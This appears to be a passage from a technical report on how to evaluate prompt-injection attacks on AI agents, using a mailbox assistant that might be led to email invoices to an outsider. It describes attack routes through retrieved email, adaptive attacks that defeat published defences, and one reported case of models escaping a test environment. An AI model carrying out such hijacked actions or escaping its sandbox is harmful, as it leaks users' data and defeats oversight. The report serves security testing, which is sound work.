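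Ravia believed that no setting available to a customer's administrators could have prevented EchoLeak. Administrators now have a setting that acts much earlier in the chain. Office 365 for IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) describes a data-loss rule that keeps messages from outside the organisation away from Copilot. With the rule on, Copilot can't help with those messages, and an employee who deals with suppliers might need that help most.

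Such a rule would probably not have stopped a more recent attack on Copilot. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack that combined prompt injection with two ordinary web security flaws and could steal email and private files after a single click. Microsoft rated it critical, according to The Next Web. The attack text came from a specially written link on a genuine Microsoft domain, so the attacker did not need Copilot to read an external email.

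## What each test result does and does not establish

A tester can paste the supplier's email into the model's context or send it through the whole mailbox system, and in either test the attack may succeed or fail. For each of these four results, the table lists the strongest claim the result supports and a slightly stronger claim that it doesn't support.

| Test and result | Strongest justified claim | Next claim, which does not follow |
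|---|---|---|
| Isolated test, attack succeeds | The model obeys this text in this context, at about the measured rate | An outsider can use the text to harm the company |
| Isolated test, attack fails | The model obeys these texts in these contexts less often than a limit set by the number of trials | The model would resist a better text, or the same text in another context |
| End-to-end test, attack succeeds | An attacker with the access used in the test can cause this harm in this configuration | The attack works often, or works on another version of the system |
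| End-to-end test, attack fails | Attempts like these cause the harm less often than a limit set by the number of trials | No attacker can cause the harm, or the model resisted the attack |

### One success and many failures

A system is exploitable if an attacker in the stated position can cause the stated harm with at least one text, so one successful example proves it. If a single test email makes the assistant send an invoice to the outside address, the system is exploitable, even if the next 900 attempts fail. Failed attempts alone can't prove that a system isn't exploitable, however many there are, because the tester would have to try every possible text against every question an employee might ask.

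An attack example is valid only if the tester used no more access than the attacker would have, the test users asked what employees would ask, and the harm happened. In the eBay study of web requests, some requests reached the attacker's server without the secret, which shows only that an attacker can make the agent contact the server.

A proof that an agent is exploitable also applies only to the configuration tested. CISA's *VEX Use Cases* (2022), which covers declarations that a product is unaffected by a flaw, ties each declaration to one version of one product. In its example, a company declares version 4.2 of a product unaffected by Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a common logging library, because it removed the faulty code before shipping. An agent's configuration includes the model, the standing instructions, the search settings and the index contents, which may change every hour. EchoLeak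 proved that Microsoft 365 Copilot was exploitable in early 2025, but Microsoft then fixed the flaw, so that proof is not evidence that Copilot is exploitable today.

Randomness makes the existence claim harder to state. Because a model's output varies from run to run, almost any output has some probability, however small. Taken literally, "an attacker can cause this harm" would then be true of nearly every agent with a mail tool. A useful version sets a threshold τ and claims that, for a system S,

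there is a text a, available to the attacker, with P(harm | a, S) ≥ τ

One success in 100 trials shows, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the true success rate is above about 0.05 per cent, so it doesn't establish that the rate exceeds a high threshold. But it shows that someone caused the harm within 100 attempts, and an outsider who can send a few hundred emails has a fair chance of doing the same.

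### When an isolated rate is an upper bound

An isolated test skips the stages at which an attack can fail to arrive or to take effect, so it is natural to read its success rate as a ceiling on the deployed system's rate. Sometimes this is right. If r, c and e are the probabilities of reach, compliance and effect for one attempt, each given the stages before it, the system's success rate is

s = r × c × e

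Since r and e can't exceed 1, s can't exceed c. However, the isolated test doesn't measure c. It measures c₀, the rate of compliance with the tester's texts in the tester's contexts. The isolated rate is certain to be an upper bound if two conditions hold:

- The deployed context elicits no more compliance than the test context.
- The tested texts are as strong as the attacker's.

The first condition failed in Chang and colleagues' email experiment, where GPT-4o-mini ran the attacker's code in 4 per cent of baseline runs but in up to 26 per cent when it found the email by searching. It also failed with some of the tuned attack texts in MemoryDojo. It fails too if the retriever happens to select the emails whose instructions the model tends to follow.

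A failure of this condition doesn't always break the bound. The isolated rate is still a ceiling as long as

c / c₀ ≤ 1 / (r × e)

In the email experiment, the model complied about 6.5 times as often in the agent as in the isolated test, so the isolated test's 4 per cent baseline would still have been a ceiling if r × e had been below about 0.15. It was higher than that because the search returned the planted email almost every time. In a mailbox with many closer matches, 4 per cent might have been a correct ceiling, but only because of weak retrieval, which the isolated test did not measure.

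The 4 per cent baseline rate is also subject to sampling error. If it came from two successes in 50 runs, the true rate could be as high as about 12 per cent (the 95 per cent upper limit), so a careful tester would use that as the ceiling. Even 12 per cent is less than half the complete agent's rate.

The second condition is harder to check, because nobody knows the strongest text an attacker could write. A tester can make the condition more plausible by putting more effort into the attacks, but can't confirm it.

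### No success in 300 trials

Suppose the attack fails in 300 end-to-end trials. If the true success rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no success is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The usual 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

So 300 failures leave an upper limit of almost 1 per cent. (Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer.) That may sound low, but an attacker who sends 100 emails needs only one to work. At 1 per cent per independent attempt, the chance of at least one success is

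1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

The table repeats both calculations for other numbers of trials.

| Trials with no success | 95% upper limit per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3.0% |

The last column shows the risk that the test has not ruled out. It is not a forecast, since the true rate may be far below the limit or even zero. To bring that risk below 5 per cent, a tester would need about 5,800 trials without a success.

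Real trials are rarely independent. If the tester puts ten questions to the system 30 times each, and each question either always or never lets the attack through, the 300 trials contain only ten independent results. The upper limit on the attack's success rate for new questions is then 26 per cent. Dependence can also hurt the attacker, because repeated attempts on one system may fail for the same reason each time, as Anthropic's Gray Swan results for GPT-5.6 Sol suggested.

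The limit applies only to texts drawn from the same source as the tested ones. Running the same 20 attack texts 10,000 times gives a very tight limit for those 20 texts, but that limit does not cover a new text that an attacker could write.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, using attacks adapted to each defence. The original evaluations of most of these defences found attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks got past most of the defences more than 90 per cent of the time.

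They used four kinds of attack. Each proposes a text, scores the result and uses the score to propose a better one. The first uses the model's gradients. The second uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write the attacks. The third is an automated search in which a language model suggests changes to the most promising texts. The fourth is a competition with more than 500 human participants. The next table shows the automated search's results against some of the prompt injection defences.

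| Defence | How it works | Success of the adaptive search |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Markers separate trusted text from outside text | over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | The software repeats the user's request after the outside text | over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training on examples of attacks teaches the model to resist them | 96% |
| PromptGuard | A separate classifier looks for attack text | over 90% |
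| PIGuard | A separate classifier looks for attack text | 71% |
| MELON | A second run omits the user's request, and matching tool calls raise an alarm | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

With AgentDojo's fixed attack texts, the attack success rate was as low as 1 per cent against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and the published rate against MetaSecAlign was 2 per cent. Stronger attack texts raised the MetaSecAlign rate almost 50-fold on the same tasks, so a tester who had treated 2 per cent as a ceiling would have been wrong.

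Nasr and colleagues give two reasons why fixed sets of attacks mislead. Developers often use known attacks to design or train a defence, so a low attack success rate on similar ones may reflect that preparation. Real attackers also look for new attacks that the defence wasn't prepared for. In the researchers' experience, defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with new attacks. If so, a low rate on a fixed set may not even help in comparing two defences.

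Surviving an automated attack is also only a partial test of a defence. On a selected group of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the human participants between them succeeded every time. Nasr and colleagues conclude that experiments can't prove a defence robust. A tester can only try hard to break it and fail, so the strength of the evidence depends on the attacker's effort. "No success in 300 trials" is much stronger evidence if an expert spent a month preparing the texts than if a colleague copied them from a public list.

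These figures do not show that 90 per cent of attacks on deployed agents would succeed. The attackers had large computing budgets, and the search against the classifiers received their confidence scores, which an outsider sending email to a company would not normally see. Nasr and colleagues say that they studied whether someone could break each defence, not how hard that would be. In the agent tests, AgentDojo placed the attack text where the agent would read it. Text tuned only to make the model comply might be hard to retrieve or might not survive rewriting by a memory system.

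The 90 per cent figures are also poor estimates for current models, since fewer than 1 per cent of Anthropic's adaptive coding attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded. But at least one attack succeeded in about a third of the scenarios, and a test using a small fixed set of attacks could have found none that worked.

### How software suppliers argue that a flaw is out of reach

Software suppliers also have to decide what follows from a flaw in one component. In reachability analysis, an engineer checks whether a product can ever run the faulty code in a library it includes. *Prove a Finding Is Not Exploitable*, from the documentation for the vulnerability-management tool DevGuard, describes how to do this by searching each program's symbol table, which lists the functions the program uses. If the faulty function appears in none of the tables, the product qualifies for the VEX reason "vulnerable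 code not in execute path". If a program calls the function but the condition that triggers the flaw can never arise, the reason is that an attacker cannot control the code. DefectDojo, another such tool, describes the first case as "present but unreachable" and the second as "reachable but not exploitable".

Alrich (2023), a consultant who took part in the VEX working group, objects that three of the five VEX reasons require the supplier to prove a negative. The table gives an example of each reason in ordinary software and a rough counterpart for the mailbox assistant.

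| VEX reason | Ordinary software | Mailbox assistant | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable code not in execute path | No program calls the faulty function | The index takes in internal mail only | An employee forwards the supplier's email to a colleague |
| Attacker cannot control the vulnerable code | The program ignores user input when it calls the function | Outsiders can supply only dates and amounts | Someone adds a field for comments |
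| Built-in protection already exists | Other code cleans the input first | The network blocks unapproved addresses | An approved service passes data on |

A negative result is easier to defend in ordinary software because an engineer can inspect the program's finite symbol table and see whether the faulty function is in it. A similarity ranking has no equivalent list. If a search doesn't return the email in 300 trials, that is evidence about how often the email is retrieved, so it can't justify a claim that the text is outside the execution path. Showing that the index excludes external mail can justify that claim, provided someone has checked the forwarding route and any other way external mail could enter the index.

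CISA describes each VEX status, even a well-supported one, as an assertion that the customer may accept or reject. Suppliers can choose "affected", "not affected", "fixed" or "under investigation". The last status fits a company whose model has obeyed an attack text in an isolated test but which has not yet tested the complete system. The isolated test is not enough to support "affected", and the company would need an argument about the system's structure to justify "not affected".

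### What bug bounties accept as proof

Bug-bounty programmes pay outsiders to report flaws, so their rules have to specify what counts as a flaw. The rules for AI products mostly require demonstrated harm to somebody. Google's 2023 rules excluded incorrect model outputs that offered no "compelling attack scenario or feasible path to Google or user harm" (Google, 2023). According to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*, the top category in Google's later programme covers attacks that change a victim's account or data "with a clear security impact".

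In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a bounty for safety problems that covers third-party prompt injection. To qualify, the attacker's text must reliably hijack a victim's agent into taking a harmful action or leaking sensitive information, and the behaviour must be reproducible at least 50 per cent of the time. Jailbreaks alone do not qualify. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* adds that the flaw must be in an active product and capable of material harm, and that any victim accounts must be the researcher's own test accounts.

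Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* requires reports to demonstrate a security impact on the service that can be reproduced on the latest fully patched version. It generally excludes prompt injections that affect only the attacker, and attacks that need extensive or unlikely actions by the user. Microsoft rates an injection's severity by its result. Theft of another user's data is critical if the victim doesn't have to do anything, and important if the victim has to click. In the category that includes prompt injection, a complete report of a critical flaw can earn $8,000 and an incomplete one $800.

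These rules require roughly what an end-to-end success supplies, but they differ from the definition of exploitability in two ways. First, the threshold can be too high. GPT-4o-mini executed the attacker's code in 26 per cent of runs, which would miss OpenAI's 50 per cent threshold, although each success could give the attacker a login key. An attack that works on one user in 20 would fall even further below the threshold, but an attacker who tried it on 100 users would have a more than 99 per cent chance of at least one success if the attempts were independent. The threshold is reasonable for a company that has to reproduce each report, but an agent can be unsafe even if attacks on it succeed less often than that.

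Second, the proof may come from unusually easy conditions, because a researcher who owns the victim's account can choose both the emails in the mailbox and the user's question. If the mailbox holds 12 emails and the question repeats the planted email's subject line, a successful attack proves that the attack path exists in the product. It is weak evidence that the search would select the planted email from among many thousands.

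Some programmes pay for findings about a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* seeks universal jailbreaks, techniques that reliably produce forbidden answers to almost any request. The company wants to prevent the forbidden answer itself, so a finding doesn't need to involve a victim's mailbox or browser. 0din, which pays for flaws in many companies' models, offers between $500 and $1,000 for getting past a model's safeguards. For this kind of harm, testing the model and its filters can be enough.

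### Assuming compromise or demanding a path

Security engineers disagree about what to do when a model obeys attack text when tested on its own but nobody has shown a complete attack. One position is to design the system as if the model can be compromised. Dehghantanha and Homayoun, in *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI*, a survey of attacks on agents, tell operators to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. They treat the model's commands as untrusted, so other software must check them before they run.

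The argument for this position is that tests can't establish the opposite assumption. However many attacks fail, the model may still obey the next one, and attack text may later enter an index that holds none now. A design that stays safe when the model obeys also needs less revision when the company changes models. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose measuring the smallest number of steps between untrusted input and a privileged action, which doesn't require a success rate. In the mailbox, the supplier's email might pass from the index to the model to the sending tool. Requiring an employee's approval adds a step. But the measure weights every step equally by default, so an approval request that employees always click through would count as much as one they read.

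Assuming that a model obeys all the text it reads doesn't distinguish between threats. Almost every useful agent reads some text from outsiders, so under this assumption almost every agent with a sending tool has a problem. A company with 40 such agents gets little help in deciding which to fix first. The assumption can also lead to rules that make an agent less useful, such as the one that keeps all external mail away from Copilot.

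The other position is that nobody should claim a threat before demonstrating a path to harm. One reason is that the people who receive reports have limited time. Daniel Stenberg, founder of the widely used data-transfer program cURL, said in Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability reports* that more than 15 per cent of submissions to his project had once turned out to be real vulnerabilities. In 2025, the share fell below 5 per cent while the number of reports doubled. He closed the bounty programme in January 2026. Those reports concerned ordinary code, but examples of a model obeying instructions in an invented context are easy to produce in large numbers, and each would take someone time to check. Another reason is that isolated tests can overstate a threat. In the retrieval experiments, the success rate of Yin and colleagues' instruction override fell by more than half once its listings had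 to compete in a real search, so a company that ranked threats by isolated results would have given it too much attention.

This position requires whoever finds the weakness to complete the attack, and that person may lack the access or time to do so. If the researchers who found EchoLeak had stopped when Copilot's filter removed their first link, they would not have demonstrated a full attack path, but Copilot would have been just as exploitable. Demonstrations also tend to come late, because a full path can exist only after someone has built the system.

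The two positions suit different decisions. When a company is deciding before deployment whether to give the assistant a sending tool or access to the finance mailbox, it should assume that the model will obey an attacker's instructions. Restrictions are easiest to add at that point, and there is no working system in which to demonstrate an attack path. If the company is choosing between two models for the same design, isolated tests with strong adaptive attacks are more useful than either position, because the rest of the system is the same.

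A demonstrated attack path is the right standard for announcing that a named product is exploitable, paying a bounty or shutting down a service that people depend on. It is also a reasonable basis for prioritizing repairs, as long as the company keeps track of undemonstrated weaknesses. But the company should not use it to judge whether a system is safe. For that, it needs a control that works even when the model obeys an attacker, and a search for attack paths that the control doesn't cover.

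If an attack works on the model alone but there is no known way to carry it out on the live system, the company can immediately remove permissions that the assistant doesn't need. This does little harm even if the threat turns out not to be real. The company can wait for an end-to-end result before telling its customers that an outsider could have read their invoices.

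## What an end-to-end evaluation needs

To find out whether an outsider could get invoices out of its mailbox assistant, the company needs a test in which the supplier's email can fail at every point where a real one could. It also needs logs that show where the email failed.

### Setting up the system

The tester first writes down who the attacker is, what access they have and what counts as harm. Here, the attacker can send emails from an ordinary outside account and buy a subscription to the same assistant, but can't read the company's mail. The harm is an invoice arriving at an address the attacker controls. A tester who made these decisions after seeing the first results might be tempted to count forwarding commands that the mail rules had blocked as harm. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly advises people testing models to define in advance exactly what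 they are measuring, because the definition limits what they can later claim. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union.

The tester then builds a copy of the deployed system, with the same model version, standing instructions, embedding model, chunk size, reranker, memory software, guards, permissions and network rules. One setting can greatly change the result, as the number of retrieved records did in the hospital experiment by Sunil and colleagues.

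The test email has to come from an outside account through the mail server. A tester who writes it straight into the index skips the spam filter and the steps that clean the text and split it into chunks.

The mailbox also needs legitimate emails that compete with the planted one for retrieval. A copy of a real mailbox has them, but it is full of personal data, so the company may prefer to replace the names and amounts or to generate new emails. To check the substitute, the tester can run the retriever alone on a sample of real questions and compare the similarity score of the K-th best legitimate chunk in the two mailboxes. If the scores are lower in the substitute, the planted email will be retrieved too easily.

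The questions should come from what employees have actually asked, and someone who isn't writing the attacks should choose them. Most will have nothing to do with invoices, so successful attacks will be rare. The tester can add extra questions about invoices, as long as the final figure gives each group its real weight. Suppose that 5 per cent of employees' questions concern invoices, and that the attack succeeds for 12 per cent of those and 0.2 per cent of the rest. The overall rate is

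0.05 × 0.12 + 0.95 × 0.002 = 0.0079

or about 0.8 per cent.

If the assistant has a memory, the tester fills it with weeks of ordinary sessions, plants the email in one session and then continues with others. Some of the later tasks should call for the action the attacker wants, because stored attack text had much more effect on such tasks. Finishing one task also must not make a later one impossible. Yang and colleagues checked this by replaying every ordered pair of tasks from the same setting before joining them. Without this check, an agent might fail because an earlier task had deleted a file it needed, and the tester might blame the attack.

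### An attacker who can practise

The attacker should be able to try the system, see what fails and rewrite the email. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025), from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), shows how much this practice can matter. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) attacked an AgentDojo agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time and the strongest new one 81 per cent. The attackers practised on some of the user tasks and measured the success rate on others, so the 81 per cent does not come from fitting the text to the test tasks.

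In AgentDojo, those attackers had to adapt only to the agent, but the mailbox attacker also has to get past the index and the search. Yang and colleagues gave their attacking model feedback on more of the system. After each practice round, the model received the number of later tasks that the attack had affected, with examples of failures. The examples showed whether the memory system had lost the text, the search had left it out, or the agent had read it but not obeyed it.

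An outsider wouldn't get this feedback from the company's own system, but could get some of it by practising on a subscription to the same product. The tester should report how many practice runs and what feedback the attacker got, because a low success rate means little without that information.

Attacks that have already worked on robust models are a good starting point. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts on 13 models, and at least one attack succeeded against every model. Attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the less robust ones, but not the other way round.

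### Three arms

The tester puts each question to the system in three arms, restoring the same starting state before each run.

| Arm | What the tester does | What the arm measures |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Sends a harmless email on the same subject from the outside account | Ordinary mistakes and normal performance |
| Forced | Inserts the attack email among the documents that the model receives | Compliance and effect once the text has arrived |
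| Planted | Sends the attack email from the outside account | The whole attack |

In the forced arm, unlike in most isolated tests, the agent keeps its real tools, permissions and network rules. The inserted text should be what the system would have delivered after cleaning and splitting, including any words the attacker added to help retrieval. The baseline in the Enron experiment left those words out. The text should also appear where the search would usually put it, since position alone changed the results for the shopping assistant.

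In all three arms, the tester checks whether the employee got what she asked for. Otherwise, an assistant that refused to read outside email would get a perfect score. Less drastic defences can also make an assistant less useful. Guo and Wei found that cleaning the markup and normalising the Unicode lowered the share of questions their system could answer by about two percentage points.

Attacks can also disrupt an agent's work when they miss their goal. In MemoryDojo, the agent with Letta's memory completed 69 per cent of its tasks when the attack text was untuned and 54 per cent when it was tuned. With Memora the share rose from 66 to 74 per cent, so tuning an attack doesn't always make it more disruptive. At the end of the long runs, Yang and colleagues also asked a question about the earlier chat history, and poisoning made the answers less accurate with three of the five memory systems.

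### What to log

The logs should let the tester find the first stage at which each attack failed.

| Stage | What to record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Ingestion | The mail filter's decision, the extracted text and the stored chunks | The filter rejected the email, or cleaning removed the attack text |
| Search | Each query, with the rank and score of the planted chunk and its competitors | Other emails matched the query better |
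| Memory | The store before and after each session, and the entries retrieved | The memory system dropped or reworded the text |
| Context | The complete input to every model call | The software cut off the end of the email |
| Model | Every reply and tool call | The model ignored or reported the instructions |
| Effect | Permission decisions, network requests and the attacker's test inbox | A control stopped the message, or it left without the invoice |

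An end-to-end evaluation needs more than a transcript. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a transcript as a log of the task instruction, the model's commentary and reasoning, its tool calls and the tools' outputs. An email that the filter rejected would not appear in this log.

Evaluators also have to read the logs, which can reveal faults in a security test, such as a dummy mail tool that reports success without attaching the file. CAISI's guidance is mainly about agents that cheat on tests. It warns that reviewing transcripts by hand can take too long and that spot checks can miss rare behaviour, so it suggests using AI tools to help. It also advises evaluators to close loopholes in their tasks.

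### An invented result for the mailbox assistant

The figures in this example are invented. The company asks the assistant 1,000 different employee questions, once in each arm. For each question, an attacking program that has practised on other questions writes a new email without seeing the question. The same email goes into both the forced and planted arms.

| Count | Clean | Forced | Planted |
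|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| The index holds the attack text | 0 | not tested | 900 |
| The attack text reaches the model | 0 | 1,000 | 90 |
| The model writes a command to send invoices to the attacker | 0 | 200 | 27 |
| An invoice arrives at the attacker's address | 0 | 70 | 9 |
| The assistant completes the employee's task | 840 | 760 | 836 |

In the planted arm, the conditional rates are 90 per cent for storage (900 of 1,000), 10 per cent for selection (90 of 900), 30 per cent for compliance (27 of 90) and 33 per cent for effect (9 of 27). Together they give

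0.90 × 0.10 × 0.30 × 0.333 = 0.009

so the attacker received an invoice in 0.9 per cent of runs. For nine successes in 1,000 independent runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval is 0.4 to 1.7 per cent. No invoice reached the attacker in the clean arm, so ordinary mistakes are an unlikely explanation for the nine.

The forced arm's success rate is 7 per cent, almost eight times the planted arm's, mainly because the search returned so few of the planted emails. But the model complied in only 20 per cent of forced runs, compared with 30 per cent of the planted runs in which the search returned the email. The tester can find out why, because both arms used the same questions. On the 90 questions for which the search returned the email, the model complied 27 times in the planted arm and 28 times in the forced arm. On the other 910 questions, it complied in only 19 per cent of forced runs (172).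 Receiving the email through the search therefore didn't make the model noticeably more likely to comply. The rates differ because the search returned the email mostly for questions about invoices, and the model was more likely to comply when it was already working on invoices.

The company can conclude that an outsider who can only send email can steal invoices from this version of the assistant. It can also say that emails from this attacking program succeed for roughly 0.4 to 1.7 per cent of questions like those in the sample. To fix the problem, it might start with the nine messages that got past the mail rules, since those rules stopped the other 18. The test doesn't measure the success rate for a better attacker or a different mailbox.

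The rate is also per question, and an email can stay in the index for months. Once an email is stored, the attack succeeds on 1 per cent of questions (9 of 900). If employees ask 200 questions while the email is there, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of causing a theft, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent.

### Repeating a question is not asking a new one

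The company could also get 1,000 runs by asking 50 questions 20 times each. This would tell it much less about other questions, because the question largely determines whether the search returns the planted email. With Q questions, R repeats of each and a success rate p, the variance of the measured rate is

[p(1 − p) / (QR)] × [1 + (R − 1)ρ]

where ρ is the correlation between two runs of the same question. It is 0 if the question makes no difference and 1 if the question completely determines the result. If ρ is 0.5, the second bracket equals 10.5, so the 1,000 runs give about as much information as 95 independent ones. At a success rate of 10 per cent, the 95 per cent margin of error would be about 6 percentage points instead of 2.

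NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) makes the same distinction for benchmarks of model ability. It separates accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second has wider confidence intervals because they account for the choice of questions. In one of NIST's examples, a group of models scored about 83 per cent on both word problems about tables and questions about logical arguments. The models answered each table problem more consistently than each logic question, but their performance varied more between table problems. Repeating each question more times would therefore help less with the table problems than with the logic questions.

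Repeated attempts help estimate what an attacker can achieve by trying again. CAISI attempted attacks with five goals 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57 per cent for a single attempt to 80 per cent for at least one success in 25. If every attempt had an independent 57 per cent chance, 25 failures in a row would almost never happen, so some cases must have been much harder than others. The goals ranged from sending a stranger a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. CAISI recommends reporting the success rate for each goal as well as the average.

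### Judging rare successes

A program can check whether an invoice reached the test inbox. Finding a reworded instruction in memory is harder, so Yang and colleagues used a language model as the judge. In their main tests, the same model, GPT-5.6-Luna, also ran the agent and processed the memories, so a blind spot in it could affect all three tasks.

A judge that works well in one test can be unreliable in another where successes are rare. Guo and Wei compared an automatic detector of obeyed instructions with human raters. It caught 498 of 560 answers that had followed an instruction (88.9 per cent) and wrongly flagged 43 of the other 840 (5.1 per cent). In that sample, 40 per cent of the answers had followed an instruction. If only 1 per cent had, and the error rates stayed the same, the detector would flag

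0.01 × 0.889 + 0.99 × 0.051 ≈ 0.059

or about 6 per cent of answers. The measured success rate would be six times too high, and about 85 per cent of the flags would be false.

The International Network recommends checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. When attacks rarely succeed, such a sample contains hardly any successes. Human reviewers should therefore check every run that the automated judge flags as successful, plus a random sample of the rest to estimate how many successes the judge misses.

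### Long runs and testers without access

Multi-session tests need many runs. MemoryDojo's mixed trajectories contain 680 task sessions, so testing four attacker goals takes 2,720 sessions for one memory system and 13,600 for all five, not counting clean runs or repeats. Replaying the 1,493 sessions of chat history adds more work, but a tester can do this once, save the resulting memory and start every arm from that copy.

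Running the search alone can save more. In the invented example, the attack text never reached the model in 910 of the 1,000 planted runs, so those runs could not have caused harm. If the software searches with the employee's own words, the tester can search for thousands of questions and run the full agent only when the search returns the email. This is less useful if the model writes its own queries, because the model then has to run before each search. The International Network says that whether cheaper versions of evaluations are good practice is still an open question.

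Customers and outside researchers usually can't see the index, the search results or the model's context. They can still put a harmless invented fact, such as a project name, in the planted email and ask the assistant about it. If the answer contains the name, the email reached the model. A missing name is weaker evidence that it didn't, because the model may have received the email and left the name out.

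Outside testers can't stop the provider from updating the system during the test. They should alternate between the arms of the test so that an update affects all of them about equally. Without internal logs, they can report how often attacks caused harm but usually can't say which stage stopped the attacks that failed.

### Safe and legal testing

To check an attack's real effects, the tester has to let it run where it can't hurt anyone. CAISI gave its agent command-line access inside a Docker container, a closed environment that stood in for the user's computer, and tested whether an attack could make the agent download and run an untrusted program. In the mailbox test, the invoices are fake, the attacker's inbox belongs to the tester, and messages to any other outside address aren't delivered. The environment still has to include the company's real mail and network rules. If it blocks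 all outgoing traffic, every attack will fail at the last stage because of a block the deployed system doesn't have.

Test environments can also fail to contain an agent. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* refers to reports this year that OpenAI models had escaped their testing environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agent should therefore have no permission to change the outer barrier, and someone should monitor that barrier during the test.

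Testing a live service by sending attack text to another person's assistant may also break computer-misuse law or the provider's terms, even if the tester means well, and may expose private data. The tester needs the owner's permission, or has to follow a bounty programme's rules and use only test accounts. Attack text that enters a shared index or memory can affect other people after the test, and deleting the original entry may leave later copies behind. An attack that copies itself, like the email worm in the Enron experiment, should never run outside a closed environment.

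### Retesting after changes

Any change to a component can change the result. A new embedding model may return the planted email for different questions, and a newly approved web service may give data another way out. The company can save the emails that worked and rerun them after each change, which quickly shows whether an old attack works again. But the attacker wrote those emails for the old system, so their failure is weak evidence that new ones would fail. After a change of model, retriever or memory system, the attacker needs to practice again on the new system.

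The mailbox also changes every day, even without a software update, so the company should repeat the planted arm on a schedule. Best practices and validated methods for monitoring AI systems after deployment are nascent, according to a NIST report by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026).

### What official guidance covers

Official guidance from 2025 and 2026 covers many parts of this design, but mostly in separate documents and as voluntary advice. In January 2026, NIST announced a draft on testing language models and agents with automated benchmarks in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft recommends test conditions tied to real use, measures of uncertainty, and claims that don't go beyond what the benchmark tested, according to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026). These recommendations all apply to the mailbox test. NIST acknowledges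 that automated benchmarks can't meet every evaluation objective and expects to publish guidelines for other kinds of tests.

The International Network's guidance of July 2026 builds on that draft but leaves out red-teaming, agent evaluations and the interpretation of results, all of which an end-to-end security test needs. It also refers to a stricter document, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity (whether results hold in real conditions) and reproducibility. Because this requirement applies to evaluations of models, an evaluation could meet it without testing a company's mailbox.

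CAISI's work on agent hijacking is the most relevant. It covers adaptive attacks, separate results for each attacker goal and repeated attempts. But its experiments used AgentDojo, so they did not test whether attack text would be retrieved from an index with many competing documents or remain in an agent's memory.

NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (August 2026) covers whole systems, including agents. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) It describes a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's objectives. The mailbox test could fit the framework, but the company would still have to choose the attacker, the entry point and the harm to measure.

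OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes a list of the ten main risks in language-model applications. Guo and Wei note that the list highlights indirect prompt injection and recommends layered controls such as sanitisation. An evaluator can run the planted arm with each control on and off to see how much it helps.

More specific guidance may follow. In January, CAISI (2026) asked for information on how to measure and improve the security of agents, and CADE's *US standards body seeks input on securing AI agent systems* reports that the responses will inform voluntary guidelines. In May, security agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada and New Zealand issued joint advice on adopting agents. In a passage quoted by the technology company TinyFish, the agencies wrote that until evaluation methods mature, organisations should "assume that agentic AI systems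 may behave unexpectedly".

### Reporting checklist

A report of an end-to-end test should give:

- the attacker's access, practice runs and feedback, and the exact harm
- the version and settings of every component, and the dates of the test
- the entry point, and any stage that the tester skipped or simulated
- the source of the questions, the number of different questions and the number of repeats
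- the contents of the index and memory, including how many documents compete with the attack text
- the counts at each stage for the clean, forced and planted arms
- the success rate for each attacker goal, with a confidence interval that accounts for repeated questions
- the method of judging each outcome, and its error rates
- the share of ordinary tasks completed in each arm
- the claim that the results support, and the changes that would require a new test
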